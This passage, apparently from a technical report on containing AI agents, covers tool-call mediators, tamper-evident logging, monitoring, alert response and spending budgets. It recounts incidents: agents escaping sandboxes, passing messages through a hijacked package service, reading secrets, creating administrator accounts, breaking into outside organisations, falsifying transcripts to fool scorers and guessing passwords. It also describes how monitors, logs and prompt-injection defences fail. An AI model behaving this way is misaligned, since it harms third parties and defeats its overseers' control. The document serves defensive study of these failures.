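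The danger of attack is harder to address. According to Rashidi, researchers at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent Cursor. The organisers did not accept tricks that only persuaded the model to say something, so these flaws were in the surrounding software, where many products now put their checks. A mediator that also holds credentials is an even more attractive target.

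A partial solution is to give each attempt its own instance of the mediator, with its own short-lived credentials. The instances can share read-only rules. An attacker who takes over one instance then gains only that attempt's access, and attempts cannot use the mediator to pass messages to one another, as OpenAI's agents did through their package service. Keeping the mediator small also helps, which is a reason to put complicated work, such as parsing results, in a separate process without credentials.

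If an agent takes control of the mediator, the remaining protection has to come from limits that the mediator cannot change. A firewall on another system can restrict which machines the mediator may contact, and an outside service can refuse operations that the mediator's credential does not cover. For example, if the mediator holds a read-only database key, the agent can read the database and falsify the mediator's decisions, but the database will still reject a command to delete records.

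## Recording actions and responding to the record

A mediator that checks every call can also log it. Investigators rely on such logs after an accident, and a person or program that reads them quickly enough can sometimes prevent one.

### What a sufficient record contains

A record is sufficient if someone who was not present can use it to decide whether an action followed the rules. Suppose again that an agent runs a scanner on `staging.example.com`. The mediator's record of the call might contain these fields:

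| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Attempt 17, agent version 2.4, started by Ana | Whose agent acted |
| Call and time | Call 41, 10:02:14 UTC | The order of events |
| Request | Scanner, with its target and all other arguments | What the agent asked for |
| Decision and rule | Allowed under rule 12, policy version 3 | Why the call ran |
| Result digest | A hash of the scanner's output | Whether a stored copy of the output is genuine |
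| Cost | 15 minutes, 60 of 60 now used | How much of the budget remains |
| Links | Parent: attempt 9. Children: none | Who delegated the work |

Nobody can reconstruct the output from its digest, so the operator also has to store any output that investigators may need. The policy needs a version number because its rules may have changed since the call.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log's format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can use the log to check that rule, however many events it contains. The paper also gives an example of why refused calls belong in the log. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or looking for a way around the policy.

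When one agent delegates to another, an investigator needs the parent link to find out where a request came from. If the first agent asks the second to fetch data, and the second agent's call exposes private information, the second agent's record shows only the immediate cause.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log records only that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The firm's authorisation server keeps the actual approvals. If the server's log is complete and contains no approval for that email, the agent broke the rule. If the server's log for that hour has been lost, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule and should not report a violation.

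### Logging, monitoring and blocking

Logging, monitoring and blocking differ in when they can change the outcome. A log on its own changes nothing during an attempt, but people can use it afterwards to repair damage and improve the rules. Monitoring, which means reading the records while the agent is still working, comes too late to prevent the action that raises the alarm but can prevent later ones. Blocking can stop a call before it runs.

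An agent can do more harm before someone responds to an alarm. If it makes a call every ten seconds and its operators take 30 minutes to stop it, it can make another 180 calls. Blocking a call before it runs avoids this, but the check has to be fast because the agent waits for it. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action and writing a protected record before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

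It is safer to keep logging and blocking independent, so that turning one off does not affect the other. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how one setting, meant only for internal use, disabled both from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. The system had not recorded any flagged traffic for review, so anyone looking for dangerous requests later had to search the raw transcripts.

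### What a hash chain can reveal

Someone who breaks into a system may try to rewrite its log. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. It uses a hash function H, which turns any input into a short value, and for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Suppose a log has three entries. The agent reads a settings file (record₁), deletes a backup (record₂) and writes a report (record₃). Starting from a fixed public value h₀, the logging program computes:

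- h₁ = H(h₀, record₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, record₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, record₃)

If an intruder changes record₂ so that the agent appears only to have listed the backups, anyone who recomputes h₂ will get a different value from the one in the log. The intruder can hide this mismatch by recalculating h₂ and h₃, which makes the chain consistent again. To detect that, the operator needs a copy of the original h₃ stored where the intruder cannot change it.

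The same copy reveals deletions from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes record₃ and h₃, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends at h₂ instead of h₃.

| What happened | Checking the chain alone | Comparing it with a copy of h₃ stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed record₂ but not the hashes | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone changed record₂ and recalculated h₂ and h₃ | Misses it | Detects it |
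| Someone deleted record₃ and h₃ | Misses it | Detects it |
| The agent took an action that nobody logged | Misses it | Misses it |

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, adds a sequence number to each entry so that the checking program can distinguish a gap from an altered row. The less often the operator copies the latest hash elsewhere, the more history an intruder can remove unnoticed. If the operator copies it after every 100 entries, up to 99 recent entries could disappear. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies hash chains to robots controlled by language models, suggests copying the hash after every privileged action in high-risk uses and once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

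The last row of the table describes a limit of any method that examines only the log. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent takes only the three recorded actions, and in the other it also sends an email that the logging program leaves out. The entries and hashes are identical in both, so checking them cannot distinguish the two histories. Digital signatures have the same limit, because a program can sign an incomplete log.

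In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own hash-chained log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Logs can also be incomplete without bad intent. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records from SWE-agent, an unmodified harness, were missing some of the model's tool calls because SWE-agent had rejected the replies containing them and logged neither the replies nor the rejections.

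### Comparing two independent records

A second record, written by a program that neither the agent nor its harness can control, can reveal what is missing from the log. Dai and colleagues kept one in the sandbox, outside the harness, and compared it with the harness's log. They treated entries found only in the outside record as signs of omission and entries found only in the harness's log as signs of fabrication. The comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs. The researchers had fixed their rules before collecting those logs, which makes the result more convincing.

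Reading a single log carefully worked much worse. One model reader identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

An outside record can leave some questions unanswered. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would remove this ambiguity. The gateway also records only what passes through it, so comparing the two records can miss an action that appears in neither.

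Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao and colleagues add that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore meet the logging requirement and still be unable to show that its log is complete.

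### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent can become administrator inside a sandbox, it can edit any log stored there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the OpenAI incident, found that some agents tried this. Their attempts made little difference because the transcripts that mattered were stored outside the sandbox.

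However, about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained some false entries. Agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could show a different command from the one that ran. The false entries METR found were small tests, meant to help fool an automated scorer rather than people, but METR may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI was describing different cases. So besides storing the log outside the sandbox, developers have to run the program that observes each action where the agent cannot alter it.

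The logging system's credentials need protection too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A sensible precaution is to let the program that writes the log add entries but not change or delete them, and to keep the monitoring system's credentials in a store that no agent workload can reach.

#### Virtual machines hide activity from security software

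Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When an agent works inside a virtual machine, this software can observe only the hypervisor, not the programs running inside the virtual machine. The isolation that protects the computer from Claude Cowork therefore also hides Cowork's activity from the company's security team. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring.

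A company could install a sensor inside the guest, but an agent with administrator rights there might disable it. Monitoring the guest's effects from the host is harder to defeat but provides less information. Using both seems best, because a sensor that suddenly stops reporting is itself a reason to raise an alarm.

#### Private data

A detailed log may contain emails, passwords and customer records, which makes it a target for thieves. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read them and keeping only the evidence an investigation would need. Keeping less evidence reduces the harm from a leak, but someone has to predict what investigators will want.

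Deleting old entries from a log also breaks its hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing the chain from digests and decisions, and storing the private content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content but keeps the rest of the row, so the chain still verifies. A digest can still reveal the original content if that content was easy to guess. For example, anyone can hash all possible phone numbers and look for a match, unless the system mixes a secret value into each hash.

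### What Anthropic found in old transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the review, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The company halted its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, and by the second it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

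The earliest of these dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also couldn't rely on the victims to raise the alarm, since the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The company believes monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

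The search, which relied on AI agents, also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found this intrusion in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others as serious.

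The search found the known cases again, which is some evidence that the method works. But a transcript with no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, so the search provides little evidence about harm confined to internal systems. Claude may also have misjudged some of the transcripts it reviewed.

Reviews on this scale depend on AI because people cannot read so much text. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access, but had to delegate much of the reading to agents they describe as often unreliable. An AI reviewer can also follow malicious instructions in the text it reads. After Anthropic's February phishing exercise, staff shared the malicious prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, before someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if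 an agent picked it up. It therefore makes sense to treat logs as untrusted text and to give an AI reviewer no tools except a way to report what it finds.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had several warnings before it shut down the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. Automated alerts followed in June and July.

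| Alert | What set it off | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A program was scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed | Discovered that agents had taken control of it, then took it offline and replaced it |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package service were behaving unusually | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation |

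The June alert came two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Staff correctly linked it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The mistake was letting the run continue after staff had detected the problem.

In July, staff responded more forcefully but focused on repairing the package service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The evaluations soon resumed, and agents got out again.

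The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine running one of the containers and created an administrator account. Early the next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

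#### New rules for responding

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

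The important change is that staff now need a good reason to let a run continue. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, the June alert would probably have led to a pause, because investigators had already confirmed that the activity was real.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning what to look for. The June alert gave staff much more warning than that, so an earlier page would have helped only if they had acted on it.

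### Blocking a call before it runs

After its July review, Anthropic deployed a classifier that checks tool calls in evaluations before they run. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to tell their monitors what each exercise permits, and to end any run that goes beyond those permissions.

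Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the intrusions it found, but this test favours the monitors because the company built them with those incidents in mind. Anthropic also tested two existing monitors on the first three incidents, and those results are better evidence of how monitors handle cases nobody has anticipated.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode denies a dangerous action but lets the agent continue. It would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and only 7% of an internal research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier is instructed to allow normal hacking exercises. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a denial, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action.

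The response to a detection can matter as much as the detection rate. In a long attack, even a monitor that flags 7% of actions will probably flag one fairly early. Ending the attempt at that first flag may prevent most of the harm, whereas blocking only the flagged actions lets the other 93% go ahead.

The other monitor reviews transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. But the monitor probably caught the research model's intrusion only because that model recognised the harm and described it in its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

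Blocking during training may also teach a model to evade monitors in general, if getting past one earns it a better score. Anthropic says it modified its classifier to avoid this before using it in training environments.

### False alarms and calls that look normal

Even a very accurate monitor can produce more false alarms than anyone could investigate properly if it checks enough activity. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 481,000 of 481 million harmless transcripts. A second, more careful stage of automated review can reduce that number, but each stage may also discard some real cases.

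False alarms are a particular problem when an evaluation involves behaviour that a monitor normally blocks, though how much of one can vary. Anthropic's standard classifiers for hacking would have stopped all three incidents, but they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each, including many before it reached the internet. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of cybersecurity evaluations because they would interrupt legitimate tests too often. A narrower monitor that flags only actions outside the exercise is more practical.

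Reviewers can also dismiss alarms too readily. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged flawed training environments, people sometimes wrongly treated the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss. OpenAI's pause rule should have a similar effect, though frequent unnecessary pauses would pressure staff to relax it.

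Some harmful calls contain almost nothing that a monitor would notice. In the February phishing exercise, an employee gave Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. Each step could look legitimate because the employee had supplied the instructions and had permission to read the credentials file.

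A rule about the order of actions can sometimes catch what a check of single calls would miss. Nian and colleagues give the example of forbidding outside connections after an agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless the data has first been cleaned. This rule works even if the agent disguises the data, because it depends on which file the agent opened rather than on what it sends. It will also block some legitimate work, such as deploying a website with a key the agent has read, so an operator may have to reserve it for the most sensitive files.

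## Budgets for calls, time and money

A budget stops an agent once it has used a fixed number of calls or a fixed amount of time or money. It works even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas a monitor can stop an agent only if it recognises what the agent is doing.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of overspending in 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive case, one user lost about $2,150. Across these cases and 47 related reports, the most common cause was a retry loop, in which software keeps repeating a step that fails. Khan searched public bug reports for signs of overspending, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs across products but not how often it happens.

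### What a budget counts

| What the budget counts | A failure it stops | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | An agent that repeats the same step or keeps guessing a password | One call that runs for hours |
| Wall-clock time | A command that hangs | Code that uses hundreds of processors for a minute |
| Processor time | Code that keeps many processors busy | A command that hangs while doing nothing |
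| Tokens | Very long reasoning or an ever-growing prompt | Charges from paid tools |
| Output size | A command that prints a gigabyte of text | A short output that contains a secret |
| Money | A cost overrun | A cheap action that does damage |

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. Processor time is the total time that all processors spend running a program, so a program that keeps eight processors busy for one minute uses eight minutes of processor time. A command stuck waiting for a password uses almost no processor time, however long it waits.

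A limit on calls only loosely limits tokens. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. One reason is that a harness usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, which is 120,000 for 15 steps and 465,000, nearly four times as many, for 30. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the effect on cost.

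A limit on steps does not reliably limit cost. Khan tested several common agent tools with a money cap and a task that caused a retry loop. The tools included LangGraph, which limited the agent to 20 steps, CrewAI, which limited it to 5 iterations, and AutoGen, which limited it to 4 turns. All three exceeded the money cap in all 30 runs, as did LiteLLM, a proxy set to check spending only after each call. The runs were nearly identical by design, so 30 are not much better evidence than one, but the result is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

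An operator can also set separate limits for different kinds of action, such as 200 file reads but only five emails, because the total number of calls is a poor measure of the damage they can do. These limits depend on how well the mediator can tell the actions apart, and it may not recognize an email that the agent sends from the shell.

### Scope, rate limits and telling the model

A per-call limit stops a single command from hanging. A limit on the whole attempt stops an agent from making endless calls that each stay within the per-call limit. Only a limit across all attempts caps total usage when a program or a person keeps starting new ones.

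Companies often rely on a monthly spending cap for an API key. Microsoft, which built the TokenOps cost-control system for agents, argues that this cap acts too late, because the run that overspent may have finished before the total is known. The cap also applies to each key separately, but one attempt may use several keys, and many attempts may share one. A provider's cap is still worth having as a last resort because no program on the customer's side can bypass it.

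A rate limit restricts how fast an agent may act. A limit of ten calls a minute still allows 14,400 calls a day, while a budget of 1,000 calls might let an agent make all of them within a few seconds, so rate limits are the better protection against flooding a service. When heavy agent traffic brought down OpenAI's package service on 4 July, the load came from many agents, each of which could have been within a reasonable budget, so the service needed a limit on their combined traffic.

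A model may ignore a budget that is only stated in its instructions. Noumi and colleagues give three reasons why an instruction such as "do not exceed one hour" can fail: a model's output varies from run to run, a long session may push the instruction out of the model's memory, and injected text may contradict it. Giving the model a tool to check how much of its budget it has used doesn't solve the problem, because an agent stuck in a loop would call that tool over and over, as one contributor points out in the developer forum thread *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*. The contributors favour a hard limit outside the agent's loop.

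Telling the model how much of an enforced budget remains can still help it use that budget well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, added a short note after each tool result that stated how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6% of questions correctly with up to 100 calls per tool. With the note, it did about as well (12.8%) with up to 10 calls per tool. Without the note, the agent made only about 14 searches per question when allowed 100, often because it treated the question as finished or as a dead end. When agents with and without the note both had 100 calls per tool, the note improved the scores of all three models tested on all three research benchmarks, but only by 1 to 2.6 percentage points. Newer models may need the note less.

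### Enforcing the limit on an attempt

When a call begins, the mediator has to apply the limits on the call and on the attempt together:

allowed time = min(call limit, attempt limit − time used)

Suppose each call may take up to 60 seconds and the whole attempt up to 600. If the agent has used 570 seconds, the next call gets min(60, 600 − 570) = 30 seconds. With only the per-call limit, that call could run for its full 60 seconds and the attempt would end at 630. The per-call limit is still needed because a command that hangs at the start could otherwise use up all 600 seconds.

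The operator has to decide what "time used" includes. A budget for tool time does not count the time or tokens the model uses between calls, so Noumi and colleagues also cap the number of turns the planning model may take. The timer should run outside the sandbox, where an agent with administrator rights can't change it.

Money is harder to limit than time because nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until it ends. The mediator can calculate the most a call could cost from the length of the prompt, the maximum length of the reply and the prices, and refuse the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget. It can also lower the maximum length of the reply, as the harness in *Concordat* (2026) does by capping each response at the number of tokens that remain.

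Khan's default method estimates cost cautiously, so it ties up four to six times what a call turns out to cost and returns the difference afterwards. Asking the provider to count the prompt's tokens makes the estimate almost exact but adds about one to two seconds per call. If the reply limit does not cover a model's hidden reasoning, neither method is safe, and the operator needs the provider's own limit on reasoning.

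### How parallel workers overspend

Suppose two workers share a budget with one call left. If checking the counter and updating it are separate steps, both workers can read it before either changes it. An atomic reservation combines both steps into one operation that no other worker can interrupt.

| Order of events | Separate check and update | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker A reads "1 left" | Worker A reserves the call, leaving 0 |
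| 2 | Worker B reads "1 left" | Worker B tries to reserve a call and is refused |
| 3 | A makes a call and writes "0 left" | A makes its call |
| 4 | B makes a call and writes "0 left" | B stops |
| Calls made | 2 | 1 |

In the left-hand column, the counter ends at zero and looks correct. An operator would have to compare it with the call log to discover the extra call.

Khan reproduced this with three workers that each spent 23 units from a shared budget of 60. Without reservations, all three saw enough money left, and together they spent 69. They overspent in all 30 trials without reservations and never with atomic reservations. Khan wrote the faulty program to show the error, so the trials don't measure how often it occurs in practice, but 11 reports in the catalogue describe the same pattern.

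The safe version was less productive. Each worker had to reserve 31 units for a call that would cost 23, and two reservations did not fit in 60, so only one worker ran. A second could have run if it had waited for the first to return its unused 8 units, because 37 would then have been available. Dividing the money in advance was worse, because each worker received 20 units, less than the required reservation, and none could start. When Khan raised the budget to 100, each share was big enough and all three finished.

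Processes that share a budget also need to share a counter. Microsoft tested TokenOps with a research agent and a summarising agent that ran as separate processes under a single $2 budget. Each process kept its own count, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft then moved the count into one shared ledger. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the ledger before a call and updates the shared one afterwards, so workers can still overspend for a short interval. A strict mode checks the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. The default is reasonable for saving money, but a limit on dangerous actions needs the strict mode.

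A system that reserves part of a budget before each call needs a rule for calls whose outcome is unclear. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, returns the reserved amount if the operation certainly never started, and deducts the measured amount if there is one. If the connection breaks and nobody can tell what happened, it deducts the maximum. This can waste some of the budget, but it prevents an agent from gaining extra calls by making its calls fail ambiguously.

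### Retries, child agents and background processes

Retries multiply when several layers of software perform them. If a harness, a client library and a proxy each try a failing request three times, one request from the model can become 27. A mediator that all the traffic passes through can count these requests, but not retries made by a proxy beyond it. It is therefore best to let only one layer retry. Some teams also retry a cheap model's failed work on an expensive model. Noumi and colleagues found that this erased the savings from using the cheap model, and they now log the failure and continue without retrying.

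Child agents can turn a small budget into a large one. If an agent with a limit of 40 calls starts five children, each child starts five more, and every agent gets its own limit of 40, the resulting 31 agents can make 1,240 calls in total.

*Concordat* avoids this by taking a child's allowance out of its parent's. A parent with 40 calls that gives 10 to each of two children keeps 20. If a parent's budget for something is limited, its child's must be too. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a child −10 calls would have gained 10. The developers fixed this in the next version, along with a bug that let agents keep working after they ran out of money. Both errors are easy to make, and a hostile agent would have reason to look for them.

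*Agent libOS* instead counts each action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and all the agents above it. This avoids reserving calls for a child agent that doesn't need them, but one busy child can use up the budget it shares with the others unless each child also has its own limit.

A command can start a program in the background and return at once, so the mediator may record a call of half a second while the program runs for an hour. Li and colleagues' test of Claude Code, in which a stopped task kept running, shows that the harness's task list may not reveal that a program is still running. The operator can count this work by measuring the processor time of the whole sandbox, and end it by destroying the sandbox when the attempt ends. Neither step stops a job that the agent has started on another company's servers. If the agent is allowed to start such jobs, each one needs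 its own time limit and a credential that expires.

### Stopping with the work saved

An agent that stops abruptly may lose its results or leave a change half finished. Noumi and colleagues recommend reserving 5 to 10% of the budget for the final report. In a 600-second attempt, the mediator could refuse new tool calls after 540 seconds and give the model the last minute to describe what it has done. The model doesn't need tools for this, and without them a misbehaving agent gains nothing from that minute. The report has to state that the budget ran out, as Inspectra's scan results do. The harness should also copy results out of the sandbox throughout the attempt, in case the report never arrives.

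The mediator should stop an attempt between calls where possible. If it kills a command that is moving files by copying them and then deleting the originals, the files may end up in both places. An interrupted database update can do more damage. An operator can reduce this risk by refusing to start a long operation that probably won't finish in the remaining time. The mediator must still kill commands that hang.

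TokenOps limits spending in stages to avoid a hard stop. When an attempt has used about 80% of its budget, the software switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has. It then shortens replies, and finally refuses all calls until a person resumes the run. In Microsoft's 27 trials, this reduced the average cost per run from 6.8 to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. Microsoft did not measure whether the answers were correct. Telling an agent to answer from what it has may well produce more guesses, so users should be able to see which answers came after that instruction.

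### Why small risks add up over many attempts

A limit on each attempt does not limit the total across all attempts. If each attempt may make 40 calls and an operator runs 500 attempts, the agents can make 20,000 calls.

For example, an agent that gets 40 guesses at a four-digit code has a 0.4% chance of finding it, because there are 10,000 possible codes. If 500 agents each try 40 different codes at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. If they can share notes and divide the codes among themselves, as OpenAI's agents could have done on their message board, they are certain to find it. Guessing is a realistic concern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with that model, describes an early version that was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation and tried common passwords to get back in. Many login systems lock an account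 after a few wrong guesses, which is a budget that applies to all attempts together.

More generally, suppose that each attempt has the same chance q of some failure, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all avoid it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An operator can also use the formula to set a limit on attempts, which is 10 if the total risk must stay below 1% with the same q.

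Anthropic has published figures that seem to fit this example. In a prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would also round to 0.1%, and the formula would then predict 4.9%.

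The larger problem is that q is an average. The test covers 19 scenarios, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and some are probably much easier to attack than others. If attacks worked in only one scenario, and each had a 1.9% chance there, the average over all 19 would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have an 85% chance of success in that scenario and none in the rest, so the average would be only 4.5%. If two scenarios shared the weakness equally, the average would be 6.5%. The reported figure lies between these two averages.

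Other results show the same gap more clearly. The table compares the formula with test results. The Claude models had no added safeguards in these tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, tool use | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60% |
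| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

For Claude Opus 5, every successful attack on computer use occurred in one of 14 scenarios. Within that scenario, about 7.5% of attempts worked, so an attacker with 200 tries was almost sure to succeed. The average across scenarios can therefore be a poor basis for setting a budget, because a company that runs an agent for one purpose has only one scenario, and it may be the weak one.

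The formula can also give too low a result, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A skilled attacker improves with each try, so q rises. Calling the attacks behind the 5 to 6% figure "adaptive" is slightly misleading. The Opus 4.8 system card explains that the testers drew them from a fixed pool of attacks that had worked against several models, although people had originally refined those attacks through repeated attempts. The coding test used an attacker trained for its scenarios, which did far better. Sharing information between attempts also raises q, which is another reason to keep them separate.

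### How large a budget should be

A larger budget can make an agent more successful, but the effect depends heavily on the task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes this about letting models think for longer, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds the same for security work. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents solved more tasks as their money and token budgets rose. In BOTS, a test of investigating attacks, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some other models.

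The researchers estimated the effect of smaller budgets by taking completed runs and counting only the successes that came within each budget. This comparison is fair because only the budget changes. However, an agent that knows it has a small budget might work differently, so the estimate may understate how well agents do with small budgets.

An agent that often reaches its limit does not necessarily need a higher one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model had used up its tokens in about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but raising the simulated limit hardly increased its success rate. The model seems to have used the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution.

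In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a very small model limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps on eight software tasks. It solved none of them at any limit, and it made more mistaken calls as the limit rose. They excluded 12 of 288 runs, all on the same debugging task, because the model timed out. The trial shows that extra steps don't help an agent that cannot do the task. It doesn't show which limit is best, and we can learn little about current models from one this weak.

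#### When extra effort leads to trouble

OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face incident suggest that extra reasoning effort can be harmful as well as wasteful. OpenAI had given agents different amounts of reasoning effort, some far more than its public products allow, and those with more were more likely to take part in the unauthorised message board.

Task difficulty mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The test's creators have acknowledged that some of the 198 may be impossible, while others may just be very hard.

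The effects of long attempts and unsolvable tasks are hard to separate, because agents work longest on the tasks they cannot solve. A long attempt gives an agent more time to find a way out of its sandbox by chance, and a hopeless task gives it more reason to look for one. Lower limits would reduce the time available, but when a task is impossible, it would probably help more to check beforehand that tasks can be solved, since that addresses the agent's reason for looking.

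An operator can also stop an attempt that isn't making progress before its budget runs out. TokenOps first corrects and then halts an agent that keeps repeating the same action with the same result. This check would miss an agent that tries a new way out of the sandbox at each step, so a monitor still has to read what the agent is doing.

#### When a limit is too tight

If a limit is too low, agents fail at tasks they could have finished, and users may respond by removing the limit. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, a low limit can also make a model look safer than it is. The Cybench results suggest that an attacker with more money would get further than the test showed. This is a good reason to give such evaluations large budgets, provided the sandbox is strong enough to contain an agent that keeps trying.

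Tight limits might also encourage shortcuts. If an agent scores points only for finished work, copying an answer may be the only way to finish in time. The evidence for this is thin, and OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, since its agents broke more rules when they had a larger reasoning budget. Developers can still easily reduce the risk by telling agents that an honest report of unfinished work is acceptable, and by scoring it above a false claim of success.

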